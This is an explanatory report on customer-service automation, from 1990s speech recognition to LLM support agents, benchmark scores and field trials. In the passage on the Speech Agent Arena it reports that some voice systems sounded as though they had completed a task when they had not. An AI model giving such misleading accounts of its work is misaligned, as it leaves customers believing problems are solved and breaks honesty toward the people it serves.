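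NYNEX, a regional phone company in the north-eastern United States, had less success recognising spoken digits. When a caller reached an out-of-service number, an operator used to ask which number they had dialled. From early 1990 a computer asked instead, and used speech recognition if the caller did not key in the number. In *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, Yashchin and Ortel (1991) analysed 1,636 recorded replies. Callers said nothing in 32% of them and added other words in another 14%. The remaining 881 contained only digits. The recogniser got 85% of individual digits right but only 49% of whole numbers.

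The computer correctly recognised a clean number in about 26% of all recordings. Silence caused more failures (32% of recordings) than misheard digits did (27%). These callers had already ignored the keypad, which probably made them harder to help than most. *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reported that the system was no more effective after three years and about 9 million calls than at the start.

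Errors in recognising digits compound, just as errors in the steps of a refund do. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, a 1997 paper from AT&T Labs, Rabiner warned companies not to automate the recognition of spoken credit card numbers until the error rate fell below 0.5% per digit. Even at that rate, a system would get at least one digit wrong in about 8% of 16-digit numbers, which Rabiner rounded up to 10%. At 2% per digit, the figure is 28%.

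If NYNEX's errors had been independent, the system would have recognised a full seven-digit number correctly only 32% of the time. The actual figure was 49%, so the errors must have clustered. The system recognised every digit from some callers and got several wrong from others, perhaps because of an accent or a noisy line. Asking the second group to repeat themselves would often have produced another error.

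### How menus and scripted bots handle a request

When a customer rings a company with a phone menu, a computer answers and plays a list of options. Each key on the phone produces its own pair of tones, which the computer uses to identify the caller's choice. It then plays the next list in a tree of menus until the caller reaches the end of a branch, where it may queue the call for the right team. If the company has linked the menu to its customer database, the computer can also ask for an account number and read out a balance or take a payment. When a linked menu hands over a call, it passes on the account number, and the customer's record appears on the human agent's screen. A caller who wants a person can usually press 0, which the industry calls "zeroing out".

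At first, speech recognition only replaced pressing keys. AT&T offered it to companies whose callers had rotary phones, and the prompt asked callers to press or say "one". Later systems let callers say "reservations" instead. The recogniser measures the frequencies in the sound, compares them with stored models of the words on its list, and uses rules about which words can follow which to choose the most likely sentence. The software then turns the speech into text and forwards it as a request, according to an IBM white paper. After that, the system works much like a phone menu.

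A scripted bot does something similar with typed messages. The simplest bots look for keywords. Better ones compare the message with examples staff have collected for each purpose, such as tracking an order or resetting a password. If the best match scores high enough, the bot follows the script for that purpose, which may involve asking for an order number, sending a link or fetching an article from the help pages. Otherwise, it can ask the customer to rephrase or pass the chat, including the messages so far, to a human agent. Staff can then add the agent's answer to the bot's material, as ContactBabel's *The UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide 2023* (2023) describes.

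A bot has to do more than match the words of a question. ContactBabel, a British research firm that surveys call centres every year, gives the example of a customer who asks "When can I expect my delivery?" A customer who has placed an order wants the arrival date, while one who has not wants to know how long deliveries usually take. The bot needs access to the company's orders to tell them apart.

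### Where they broke down

| Difficulty | Touch-tone menu | Speech recognition | Scripted bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that isn't on the list | The caller guesses an option or presses 0. | The system asks again or picks a wrong word that sounds similar. | The bot picks the nearest purpose or asks the customer to rephrase. |
| Accents and noise | No effect. | More errors, often for the same callers each time. | No effect on typed text, though unusual wording causes errors. |
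| Several problems in one contact | The caller must go through the menu again. | The same. | The bot usually follows one script and ignores the rest. |
| No link to the account | The menu can only direct the call. | The same. | The bot can give only general information. |

In February 2012 the trade website Call Centre Helper asked its readers about their phone menus, and 425 replied. Those who used speech recognition reported average accuracy of about 70%, with answers from 30% to 90%, and many complained about regional accents. A consultant told the site that a new system typically managed only about 50%, but careful tuning could raise this to around 90%. Call Centre Helper's *Contact centres hang up on speech recognition* also reported that about 15% of requests could fall outside the system's list.

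Suppliers usually claimed 90% to 98% accuracy, and unlisted requests explain a good part of the gap. If 15% of requests are not on the list, a system that recognises 90% of the listed ones gets only 77% of all requests right. At an overall accuracy of 70%, about half of the failures would come from unlisted requests and half from misheard words. The 70% figure is rough because only 18% of the centres with phone menus used speech recognition, so it rests on the impressions of fewer than 80 people.

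Averages also hide the callers for whom a system hardly ever works. STAMMA, a British charity for people who stammer, surveyed them about their most recent call to a business. Voice recognition had failed to understand 24% of them, and 14% said the other end had hung up when they stammered (STAMMA, 2025). These figures come from well after the scripted period, so better recognisers had not solved the problem for everybody.

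The lack of access to accounts was partly a choice. In 2011 ContactBabel noted that human agents on web chat rarely asked customers security questions, so they could not discuss a customer's account. It saw no good reason for this and suggested the cause might be cultural. ContactBabel made almost the same complaint in its 2023 guide. A bot on such a channel could not have discussed a customer's bill either, however well it understood the question. Because asking for a date of birth requires no new technology, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view more strongly than any evidence about accuracy does.

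### Adoption in Britain

ContactBabel's annual surveys give the longest record of how these systems spread. Robinson's *IVR usage is still widespread* reports that the share of British call centres with touch-tone menus rose from 46% in 2004 to 56% in 2009. By 2012 it had reached 68%. The share with speech recognition was 8% in both 2004 and 2009 and 10% in 2012. The 2009 survey covered 210 managers, so a two-point change could be due to chance.

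Steve Morrell, who wrote ContactBabel's guides, said in 2009 that cuts in capital spending had put speech projects on hold. But speech recognition had made no progress in the five years to 2009, and most of that period came before the financial crisis, so the crisis can't fully explain the lack of progress.

Most phone menus sorted calls for human agents to answer. ContactBabel's *The UK Contact Centre Decision Makers Guide 2011* (2011) found that only 32% of centres let callers complete any task by phone without a person. Those centres automated an average of 12.4% of their calls, ranging from 0.3% in insurance to 23.4% in finance. Across the industry, automated systems handled about 4% to 5% of contacts.

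Many customers also left the automated systems for an operator. In 2009 about 17% of the calls that entered self-service ended this way. The average was 10.5% in 2011 and 13% in 2022, but centres varied widely. In 2011 half of them lost no more than 3.5% of these calls, while a quarter lost 13% or more.

Phone automation progressed slowly, but companies also automated customer service through their websites. In 2011, 76% of managers said that self-service on a website suited their business better than speech recognition. By 2022, 58% of centres let customers manage their accounts online, and ContactBabel estimated that an automated web session cost between a fortieth and a hundredth as much as a call. The figures for phone automation leave out people who check a balance on a website, so speech recognition appeared to fail partly because websites handled the same tasks more cheaply.

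### Scripted bots from 2016 to 2022

Chatbots had an easier start than speech recognition because customers typed their questions, so accents did not matter. ContactBabel found that bots handled 2% of British web chats without a human agent in 2015, 4% in 2019 and 19% in 2022. In another 31% of chats in 2022, a bot began the conversation and a human agent finished it. By then, 34% of centres, and 52% of the largest ones, had a chatbot.

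Automation grew from 2% to 19% of web chats in seven years, but the 19% amounted to only about 1% of all customer contacts, because web chat accounted for about 5% of them. Chats were also getting cheaper for companies to handle. The average web chat cost £3.19 in 2022, compared with £6.26 for a phone call. Automation was only one reason for the lower cost, because human agents can also handle about two chats at once.

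Bots' success rate depended heavily on the type of problem. The research firm Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, when companies had barely begun to use large language models in customer service. It reported that customers who used a chatbot at some stage resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Only 8% of those surveyed had used a chatbot in their latest contact with a company. If the resolution rates come from that group, they are based on about 40 people with several kinds of problem. Human agents who took over from the bot may also have solved some of the problems counted as resolved.

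The pattern is still plausible. Recognising "you charged me twice" is no harder than recognising "I want to return these shoes", but resolving the complaint is. A return usually follows a published rule and leads to a label the customer can print, while a disputed bill needs someone with the records and the authority to settle it. Better language recognition would not have given the bot those records or that authority, although a more capable system could have made better use of them.

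Customers did not know which problems a bot could solve. They were only 2% more likely to use one for a return than for a billing dispute, despite the large difference in results. A menu lists what it can do, but customers facing an empty text box may assume they can ask for anything. In 1997 Rabiner recommended that speech systems remind callers what they could say at each point. Gartner (2026) was still advising companies to start with a few types of problem that a bot reliably solves, tell customers what they are, and expand only once performance is good. AT&T took a similar approach when it automated collect calls.

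Customers often failed to fully resolve even simple problems through self-service. Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 about self-service of every kind, including websites. They fully resolved 14% of their problems that way, and 36% of those they described as "very simple", according to BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved*. If the main obstacle were the technology's poor understanding of complicated requests, customers should have resolved far more of the very simple problems.

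### Accuracy, money and design

In 2011 ContactBabel asked managers what discouraged them from moving from touch-tone menus to speech recognition. The table combines the "important" and "very important" responses for each reason.

| Reason | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Self-service on the web suits us better | 76% |
| The initial cost is too high | 63% |
| Running and maintaining it costs too much | 62% |
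| Touch-tone menus already do what we need | 61% |
| Our customers wouldn't like it | 57% |
| Our business doesn't suit self-service | 47% |
| Speech recognition is too unreliable | 46% |
| We lack the IT staff to run it | 45% |

Unreliability ranked near the bottom of managers' reasons for not using speech recognition, well behind cost. This suggests that accuracy alone did not hold the technology back, but the reasons overlap. Managers who expected customers to dislike speech systems may have been thinking of the systems' mistakes. Accuracy also depended on spending. A company could raise it from about 50% to 90% by tuning the system, which meant studying real calls, adding missing words and rewriting prompts. A manager who found a well-tuned system too expensive might have accepted a cheaper one that worked.

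In 2012, 23% of large call centres used speech recognition, compared with 6% of small ones, although both could buy the same software. Large centres could recover the cost of building and tuning a system faster because they handled more calls. ContactBabel put the average cost of a call in 2011 at £3.97 for a live call and 58p for an automated one, a difference of £3.39. Suppose a system costs £250,000 to build and tune, an invented figure, and completes 12.4% of calls. A centre with 1 million calls a year would save about £420,000 a year and recover the cost in about seven months. A centre with 100,000 calls would save about £42,000 a year and need about six years. These savings are probably overstated, since the calls that machines complete are usually shorter than average, so the small centre would probably need even longer.

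Large companies adopted automation quickly when the savings justified it. The American retailer Sears began using speech recognition for calls to 130 of its stores in the 1997 holiday season and soon extended it to the other 708. The system recognised more than 1,000 words, with about 90% accuracy on listed requests. It handled about 150,000 calls a day, and Sears estimated that it paid for itself in three months, according to the trade publication TMCnet.

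Connecting a speech system to the other systems around it could take longer than teaching it to recognise speech. In 1998 American Airlines wanted to let its best customers say their frequent-flyer numbers instead of keying them in. The project took eight months and involved several suppliers. *Giving voice to customer service* (Rossheim, 1999) quotes the manager in charge as saying that a key question had been "If there was a problem, whose problem was it?" By contrast, Unity Healthcare, a group of American hospitals, set up a system that let staff call a colleague by saying the colleague's name. It needed only a list of employees' names, was running within a couple of days, and saved about 80% of one full-time job.

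Poor design could spoil a system even when the speech recognition was adequate. In 1998 Foodline, a restaurant booking company in Boston, launched a speech system whose prompts often left callers unsure how to answer. The supplier could not fix it. The following year Foodline started again with another supplier, which was much better at wording and recording prompts, and opened the new service in New York. Foodline also replaced the recognition software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the design.

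In 2011, call centres that relied mainly on speech recognition lost 17.3% of self-service calls to operators, twice the 8.6% lost by centres that relied mainly on touch-tone menus. By 2022 speech recognition had improved, and only a third of the managers who used it still blamed its accuracy or ease of use for lost calls, which ContactBabel called a major improvement. Yet the loss rate had risen to 19% for speech systems and 11% for touch-tone menus. If mishearing had been the main reason callers gave up, the rate for speech should have fallen.

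ContactBabel suggested other reasons for the difference. Speech systems often offer an operator early in the call, and callers may not know what to say to the system. Companies may also have used speech for harder requests, which would have kept failures high even as accuracy improved. Asked in 2022 why customers abandoned automated phone systems, 58% of managers said customers didn't trust the system or wanted reassurance, and 56% said it didn't offer what they needed. Callers might have given different reasons.

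Suppliers and consultants claimed that better design could bring very large gains. According to ContactBabel's guides, a company that adds automated phone service without much thought may use it to complete fewer than 20% of possible calls, while one that designs it around customers, promotes it and keeps improving it can complete up to 90% of relevant ones. This claim appears almost word for word in the 2011 and 2023 editions without supporting survey figures, and software suppliers sponsor the guides. The two percentages may also not be comparable, since "possible" and "relevant" calls could be different groups. The survey data do show a wide, though smaller, gap between centres. In 2022 the average centre with automated phone service completed 18% of calls that way and the median centre only 11%, so a minority must have done much better than the rest.

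McKinsey's *Why IVR still matters in an AI world* reports that seven in ten companies contain 30% of calls or fewer within their automated phone systems, and that too many rely on menus that have changed little since the 1990s. Companies could often improve these menus without replacing the core technology, by finding the points where callers gave up and redesigning those parts. This is good evidence that organisations were slow to act, since they already had the equipment and the records of where it failed. But the gain was limited. McKinsey, which sells this kind of work, reports that its most successful clients cut calls to human agents by more than 10%, with the help of some newer software.

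Slow organisations and high costs best explain why so many companies did not automate even simple requests. In 2011, 38% of British centres offered no automated phone service, although they believed it could handle some of their calls. The limits of the technology better explain why the companies that did invest automated only simple requests. Utilities, which had used automated phone lines for years, completed 15% of calls this way in 2011 and thought they could reach only about 20%. Public bodies, which had less experience, completed 8.6% and expected to increase that share several times over. If the utilities' estimate was more realistic, a company that made the best use of the tools of the time would still have needed human agents for about four calls in five.

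## How much LLM support agents resolve without a person

Large language models removed the most obvious limit of phone menus and scripted bots, which could handle only a fixed list of requests. But LLM support agents still need records and authority, and scripted bots could not settle disputed bills without them. How much an LLM agent can resolve therefore depends on both the model and what the company has connected to it, and there is much better evidence about the model than about those connections.

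### How an LLM support agent handles a request

Suppose a bank customer has lost a wallet and asks the bank to freeze the card inside it. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, use this case to illustrate a test of support agents. A system would typically work through it like this:

1. It asks for details such as a name and date of birth and compares them with the bank's records.
2. It searches the bank's policy documents and copies the relevant passages into the text the model is working from. Engineers call this retrieval.
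3. It looks up the account by calling a tool, which is a function in the bank's software that developers have opened to the model. The model writes the function's name and the details it needs, and the bank's software runs the function and returns the result.
4. It decides what to do and calls another tool to do it. Here the rules for that card and the customer's recent transactions mean that it should cancel the card, although the customer asked only for a freeze.
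5. It reads the record again to check the change and tells the customer.
6. If no tool covers the request, a rule forbids it or the customer is losing patience, it hands the conversation over to a human agent.

This design copes with much of what defeated earlier systems, such as customers who use their own words, change their minds or raise two problems at once. In *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones*, Rojas-Galeano (2025) gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a list of the 23 end points of an invented phone company's menu. It chose the right one for 89% of 230 complaints without the examples that staff have to collect for a scripted bot. It did worst on "mobile device support", which sat beside "call and text issues" in the menu, so poor menu design probably caused some of its errors. Another model wrote the complaints, and real ones would be messier.

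Most of the remaining limits are on the company's side. Policy documents go out of date or contradict each other. A human agent who has heard a correction from a colleague will ignore the old page, but the model may follow it. The company may not let the system waive a fee, however clear the case. Some account systems are so old that staff can use them only through a screen, so somebody has to build a function that a program can call. American Airlines needed eight months to connect a speech system to its other systems in 1998. A model that is better at conversation doesn't shorten that kind of job, though one that writes code might.

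### Tools that help human agents

Some of the best-known evidence that AI makes support work more productive comes from tools that suggest replies to human agents, rather than tools that resolve issues without a person. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied one such tool in *Generative AI at Work*, using data on about 5,000 agents at a software company. Agents with access to it resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

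*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Using the tool cut response times by about 12% for the weakest fifth of human agents. The strongest fifth became about 9% slower, and their customers were more likely to contact support again within ten minutes.

Results like these are weak evidence about whether LLMs can replace human agents. An agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour spends 13% less time on each, so a company with a steady number of contacts could cut agent hours by at most 13%. A person still handles every contact and can catch the tool's mistakes.

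### Two field experiments on replacing human agents

The most informative trial of an LLM support agent on real customers also comes from Alibaba, which employed about 38,000 service workers on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the system on chats it could attempt, while still answering other chats themselves. Another 345 answered every chat without it. A rule-based chatbot had already dealt with some enquiries, probably the easiest, before either group saw them.

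Alibaba judged only 5.8% of the remaining chats suitable for the system. These were standard problems covered by the company's written procedures. A second program monitored each conversation and called in the supervisor if the request was beyond the system or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in on their own judgement. The table compares the outcomes of the 11,069 chats the system handled with those of similar chats that human agents handled from start to finish.

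| How the chat went | Share | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system finished it alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| The monitor flagged a request beyond the system | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
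| The monitor flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |

When the system could handle a chat alone, it was fast and apparently solved the problem about as often as a person did. But it needed help from human supervisors with almost two-thirds of the chats that Alibaba had picked as suitable, and those chats took longer than if a human agent had answered from the start. Overall, suitable chats became 17% shorter and their ratings fell by 0.41 points. The supervisors' other chats became slightly faster and better rated, because the system had taken over part of their work.

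Alibaba could have improved some of these results without a better model. The monitor usually detected frustration only after the conversation had gone badly. Supervisors who took over at that point sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. Wang and colleagues think the supervisors had concluded that these chats could not be saved. An earlier alarm or a dedicated team of supervisors might have helped, although such a team would spend all day with angry customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary ones.

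The overall comparison between workers uses random assignment. The rows of the table compare chats matched on twelve characteristics, which is weaker evidence, and only 17% of customers left a rating. Alibaba nevertheless gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

#### Calling people who owe money

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder job for a machine, persuading people to repay overdue loans. A Chinese consumer lender had used automated callers for this since 2018. These callers were closer to scripted bots than to LLM support agents, since they sorted each reply into one of seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice.

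The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to one of two groups. People called the first group throughout, while an automated system called the second from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. By the fifth day, the automated system had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Human callers closed most of the gap within days, but a difference of 0.8 points remained at day 30 and barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first been called by the automated system were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next twelve payments.

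In a separate comparison of small debts, machines did nearly as well as human callers with borrowers who had good credit scores, who may only have needed a reminder. Machines did much worse with other borrowers. On the first call that a borrower answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was a machine, and those who promised a machine were less likely to keep their word.

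The lender upgraded its automated callers five times. The most successful upgrade raised collections through day 5 by 3 points, but human callers collected 3 points less on day 6 because the remaining borrowers were harder to persuade. A company that judged the upgrade only by the machine's results would have counted a gain that largely disappeared a day later. Support centres face the same risk when a bot takes the easy contacts and human agents' average handle time rises.

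An LLM would hold a better conversation than these callers did, but that wouldn't necessarily make people feel bound by a promise to it. Most support calls don't require a promise.

### The τ-bench tests

Field experiments take years to publish, so the systems they describe are old by publication. Researchers can run simulated tests on new models within weeks. The most widely used of these tests is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Sierra, an American company that sells LLM support agents, released in June 2024.

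In each task, one language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, such as exchanging one item in an order and cancelling another. The model under test plays the support agent, with a policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an attempt in the original test succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as the answer key requires and the agent has told the customer everything the task calls for. The test gives no credit for politeness, and an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if the customer is satisfied.

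#### Repeated trials

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that a system solves the same task in all of k separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass^k = pᵏ

If a system handles a problem correctly 90% of the time, the probability that it does so for eight customers in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

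If the system instead always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, its pass^8 is 90%, the same as its success rate on a single attempt. A company can therefore compare pass^k with pᵏ to get an idea of how predictable the failures are.

#### Airline, retail and telecom requests

In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks. When it tried each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a Japanese version of the benchmark and on the English original. In Japanese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 91% of airline tasks, 85% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87%, 81% and 85%.

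The telecom tasks, which Sierra added in June 2025, are unlike the others because the customer has to do part of the work, such as changing a phone setting. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), models initially scored 18 to 25 points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they acted alone. Recent telecom scores suggest that the best models have largely overcome this difficulty.

Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were impossible or had an answer that depended on luck. For example, the customer might never say which of several cards to charge. On the 41 English airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. Another flaw raised scores, because the software ignored runs in which a model returned nothing or a garbled command. Correcting this cut one very small model's airline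 score from 93% to 29%, but made little difference to strong models.

Flawed tasks don't explain all the failures. The best of the 13 systems listed in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* solved 83% of the 26 airline tasks that researchers there judged sound. *Lost in Simulation* makes the more general objection that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

#### A bank with 698 documents

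The original tests give the model a short policy and a complete list of tools, whereas real companies have longer manuals. Shi and colleagues built a test around an invented bank with 698 documents, which the model must search to find the rules and most of the tools. A typical task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that this setup resembles most real deployments, since a company's internal knowledge was not in the model's training data.

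When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave models the right documents, the best score rose only to about 40%. Finding the information was therefore a smaller problem than applying it. In one example from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so handling the requests in the wrong order leaves the account in the wrong state. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that complicated links between products caused about 14.5% of failures.

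By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%. It searched about half as often as GPT-5.2, with more precise queries, and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Sierra also found that weaker models, unlike strong ones, often did the right thing and then added something nobody had asked for, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card. At the start of December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, with 51.3%. The leaderboard's set-up may differ from Sierra's, but the best score has roughly doubled in nine months, and models that search for themselves now do better than the best model did in March when given the right documents.

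If a task takes 9.5 independent steps and fails if any step fails, the rise in the success rate from 25.5% to 51.3% implies that the success rate per step rose from about 87% to 93%. To solve 90% of the tasks, a model would need to get about 98.9% of steps right. These estimates are rough, because some tasks take 33 calls and others only one.

GPT-5.5's failures were also fairly predictable. It solved 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 37.4%, so if every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only 2% of them all four times. A bank could therefore find the kinds of request that the model nearly always handles correctly and send it those, although in May they made up only about a fifth of the test.

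#### Voice

LLM agents used to do much worse on the phone than in chat. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of the airline, retail and telecom tasks into spoken calls. GPT-5 solved 85% of them in text. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI solved 31% to 51% on a clean line with American accents, and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and varied accents. xAI's system lost 38% of its clean-line performance because of accents alone, while Google's was almost unaffected. A system that misheard a name could fail to verify the caller's identity, and then it couldn't complete the rest of the task.

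Since then the gap has mostly closed. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of speech models in late November 2026, which uses a newer version of the test, OpenAI's August 2025 model scored 30% and the leader, Phonic 1, scored 80%. OpenAI's newest system scored 75% by having the voice model keep talking while a second model reasoned and called the tools. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, an earlier jump to 67% in April 2026 came from a voice model that could reason before acting.

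Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports a test in which paid participants spoke to two unnamed systems and tried to complete tasks such as ordering a takeaway. The most successful system made the right final tool call in 94.7% of conversations. The system participants liked best did so in only 74.6%, and some calls sounded as though the system had done the job when it had not.

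| Test | Earlier best or leading model | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail, text | Under 50% (June 2024) | 91% and 85%, in Japanese |
| Bank with 698 documents, text | 25.5% (March 2026) | 51.3% |
| Airline, retail and telecom, voice | 30% (August 2025 model) | 80% |

### Vendors' resolution rates

Companies that sell LLM support agents publish much higher resolution rates than Alibaba's trial would suggest, and these rates have risen as models improved. Vendors define resolution differently, and many announce only their best improvement. In April 2026 Sierra said that its own search models had raised resolution rates by up to 16 points, without giving the starting rate or the typical gain. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* quotes a customer whose success rate on its hardest test calls rose from 69% to 95%. The customer had both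 switched to a new model and rewritten its instructions, so the rise can't be credited to the model alone.

The choice of denominator can matter more than the choice of model. Alibaba's 2024 system gives three very different answers:

| Chats resolved without a person | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of the chats the system handled that needed no takeover | 35% |
| The same, without customers who probably came back within a week | About 20% |
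| Share of all chats, if the system had handled every suitable one | About 2% |

The 20% estimate is based on the assumption that these customers came back as often as Taobao's customers in general, 43% of whom contacted the company again about the same problem within seven days. The repeat-contact rate for human agents was similar, so counting only lasting solutions would lower their figures too.

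Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves without asking for more help, so the measure can include customers whose problems were not solved. The Speech Agent Arena illustrates how this can happen, since a caller who wrongly believes that the system has booked an appointment hangs up satisfied. More fluent systems may make this error harder to detect, because customers have less reason to suspect a mistake.

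Vendors have some reason to report resolution rates accurately, since a client that pays per resolution can check its own records. Clients can't check forecasts in the same way. Matthias Goehler of Zendesk, which sells customer service software, predicted in *Automating Call Centers with AI* (Communications of the ACM) that 80% of chat and email would be automated within a year or two. He expected voice to take three to five years because speech technology still needed to improve. In the tests, voice has improved much faster than that, so speech recognition is unlikely to be the main cause if phone automation does take until 2030.

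### Model errors and missing connections

In 2024, the best models failed more than half of the simulated requests, and a person had to step in on 65% of the chats that Alibaba had chosen for its system. Weak models were largely to blame for the slow pace of deployment at that time.

Agent error is now a much weaker explanation for failures on routine text requests. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the cause of failed runs. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, failed 85 of 834 runs in Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 34 of these failures to GLM-5.2, 43 to the simulated customer and 8 to the test itself. GLM-5.2's own errors therefore spoiled about 4% of all its runs. The figure for another open model, Qwen3.5-397B, was 7%. In early 2026, by contrast, Ray and colleagues attributed 79% to 90% of the failed voice calls they reviewed to the voice system.

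These tests cannot measure how often missing connections are the problem, because their designers supplied every necessary tool in working order. Few real companies have manuals as orderly as the bank documents Shi and colleagues used. They generated the documents from a single consistent database, edited out duplicates, and had two reviewers confirm that each task was solvable.

The Alibaba trial doesn't settle the matter either. The company sent only 5.8% of chats to the model, so even a perfect model could not have resolved more than that. The other 94% went straight to human agents because Alibaba considered them non-standard. Wang and colleagues do not separate the chats that needed judgement from those for which nobody had built a procedure or a tool. The most common reason for a rescue, "beyond the system's ability", could cover both kinds.

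The balance shifts as models improve. Suppose a company has given its system the documents, tools and permissions needed for 60% of requests, and the rest go to human agents.

| Model's success rate on connected requests | Resolved | Model errors | No connection | Missing connections as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (routine requests in 2024, or hard banking requests now) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 57% |
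| 90% (routine requests now) | 54% | 6% | 40% | 87% |

Moving from the weaker model to the stronger one nearly doubles the share of requests resolved, but even a model that never made a mistake would add only another 6 percentage points. Further progress depends on connecting more requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. If Patel is right, a good enough model could make many of the connections itself, but it would still need permission from someone at the company.

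The 60% is a guess, and the real figure must vary widely between a new online shop and an old insurer. Repeating Alibaba's experiment with a 2026 model, on the same kinds of chat and with the same tools, would show how much of the 65% was due to the model.

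## Whether customers accept automated service, and the rules on reaching a person

An LLM support agent can resolve a problem only if the customer is willing to deal with it, even when it has every record and permission it needs. The third explanation of the slow pace is that many customers are unwilling, and laws increasingly let them refuse. Their reasons matter for forecasting, because customers who dislike wasting time should become more willing as the systems improve, but those who dislike dealing with machines may not.

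### The GetHuman campaign

In 2005 Paul English, a Boston entrepreneur, posted on his blog a list of key presses that took callers past companies' phone menus to a person. He told NPR (2005) that it had received more than a million hits in a few months. He hoped companies would notice how hard people were working to avoid their menus and would then simplify them. UPI's *Campaign to get human at customer service* (2006) reported that he had started a website, GetHuman, which set out how companies should treat callers and asked visitors to rate the companies.

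By November 2006 the site listed shortcuts for 500 companies and government agencies and had about 10,000 visitors a day, according to The Seattle Times' *Navigating the automated-phone-system maze* (2006). The department store Macy's had promised a year earlier to make it easier to reach a person, but its menu still asked callers for their Social Security number before transferring them to the credit department.

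Companies put up with complaints about automated menus because the menus were cheap. ABC News' *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* (2005) put the cost of a call at up to a dollar a minute with an American agent, about 40 cents with an Indian agent and less than 15 cents with a computer. Six minutes in a menu could therefore cost a company less than one minute with an American agent. The company paid nothing for the caller's time, but it lost money if the caller took their business elsewhere.

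The industry replied that people objected to bad design rather than to automation. Wes Hayden, who ran the call centre software company Genesys, argued in a 2006 article that English was mostly wrong. His best example was flight information, as Klie reports in *Wes Hayden, CEO and President, Genesys Telecommunications Laboratories*. Callers used to wait on hold for a reservations agent to ask when a plane would land, and a simple speech system answered them at once.

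Genesys also surveyed nearly 4,500 consumers on several continents. About 61% thought call centres were doing a better job than three years earlier, and 12% thought they were doing worse. The main frustrations were long holds (67%), too many prompts or wrong options (57%) and having to repeat information (52%). All of these waste callers' time, and the longest waits are usually for a person. But 76% of those who described bad experiences said they had felt pushed into self-service. This supports English's complaint, which was mainly about companies that refused to let him talk to anyone.

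Hayden expected the same complaints to top the list three or four years later, however much the systems improved, because people remember bad calls for a long time. If he was right, some of customers' reluctance today comes from their experience with older systems.

### When a bot is worth trying

Some of customers' apparent dislike of automated service comes from a reasonable expectation that it will take longer. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with a company. More than three-quarters of those who had used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who had spoken to a human agent. But chatbots solved only 34% to 42% of problems, while human agents solved 79% to 87%.

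A customer who goes straight to a person waits in the queue and then talks to the agent. A customer who tries the bot first spends time with the bot and, if it fails, has to do all of that as well. If the agent always succeeds, trying the bot saves time on average when:

time with the bot < bot's success rate × (queue + time with the agent)

Suppose a customer waits a minute in the queue and the agent then takes the typical 190 seconds. A bot that succeeds 38% of the time is worth trying only if it takes less than 95 seconds. At a 90% success rate, it could take up to 225 seconds and still be worth trying.

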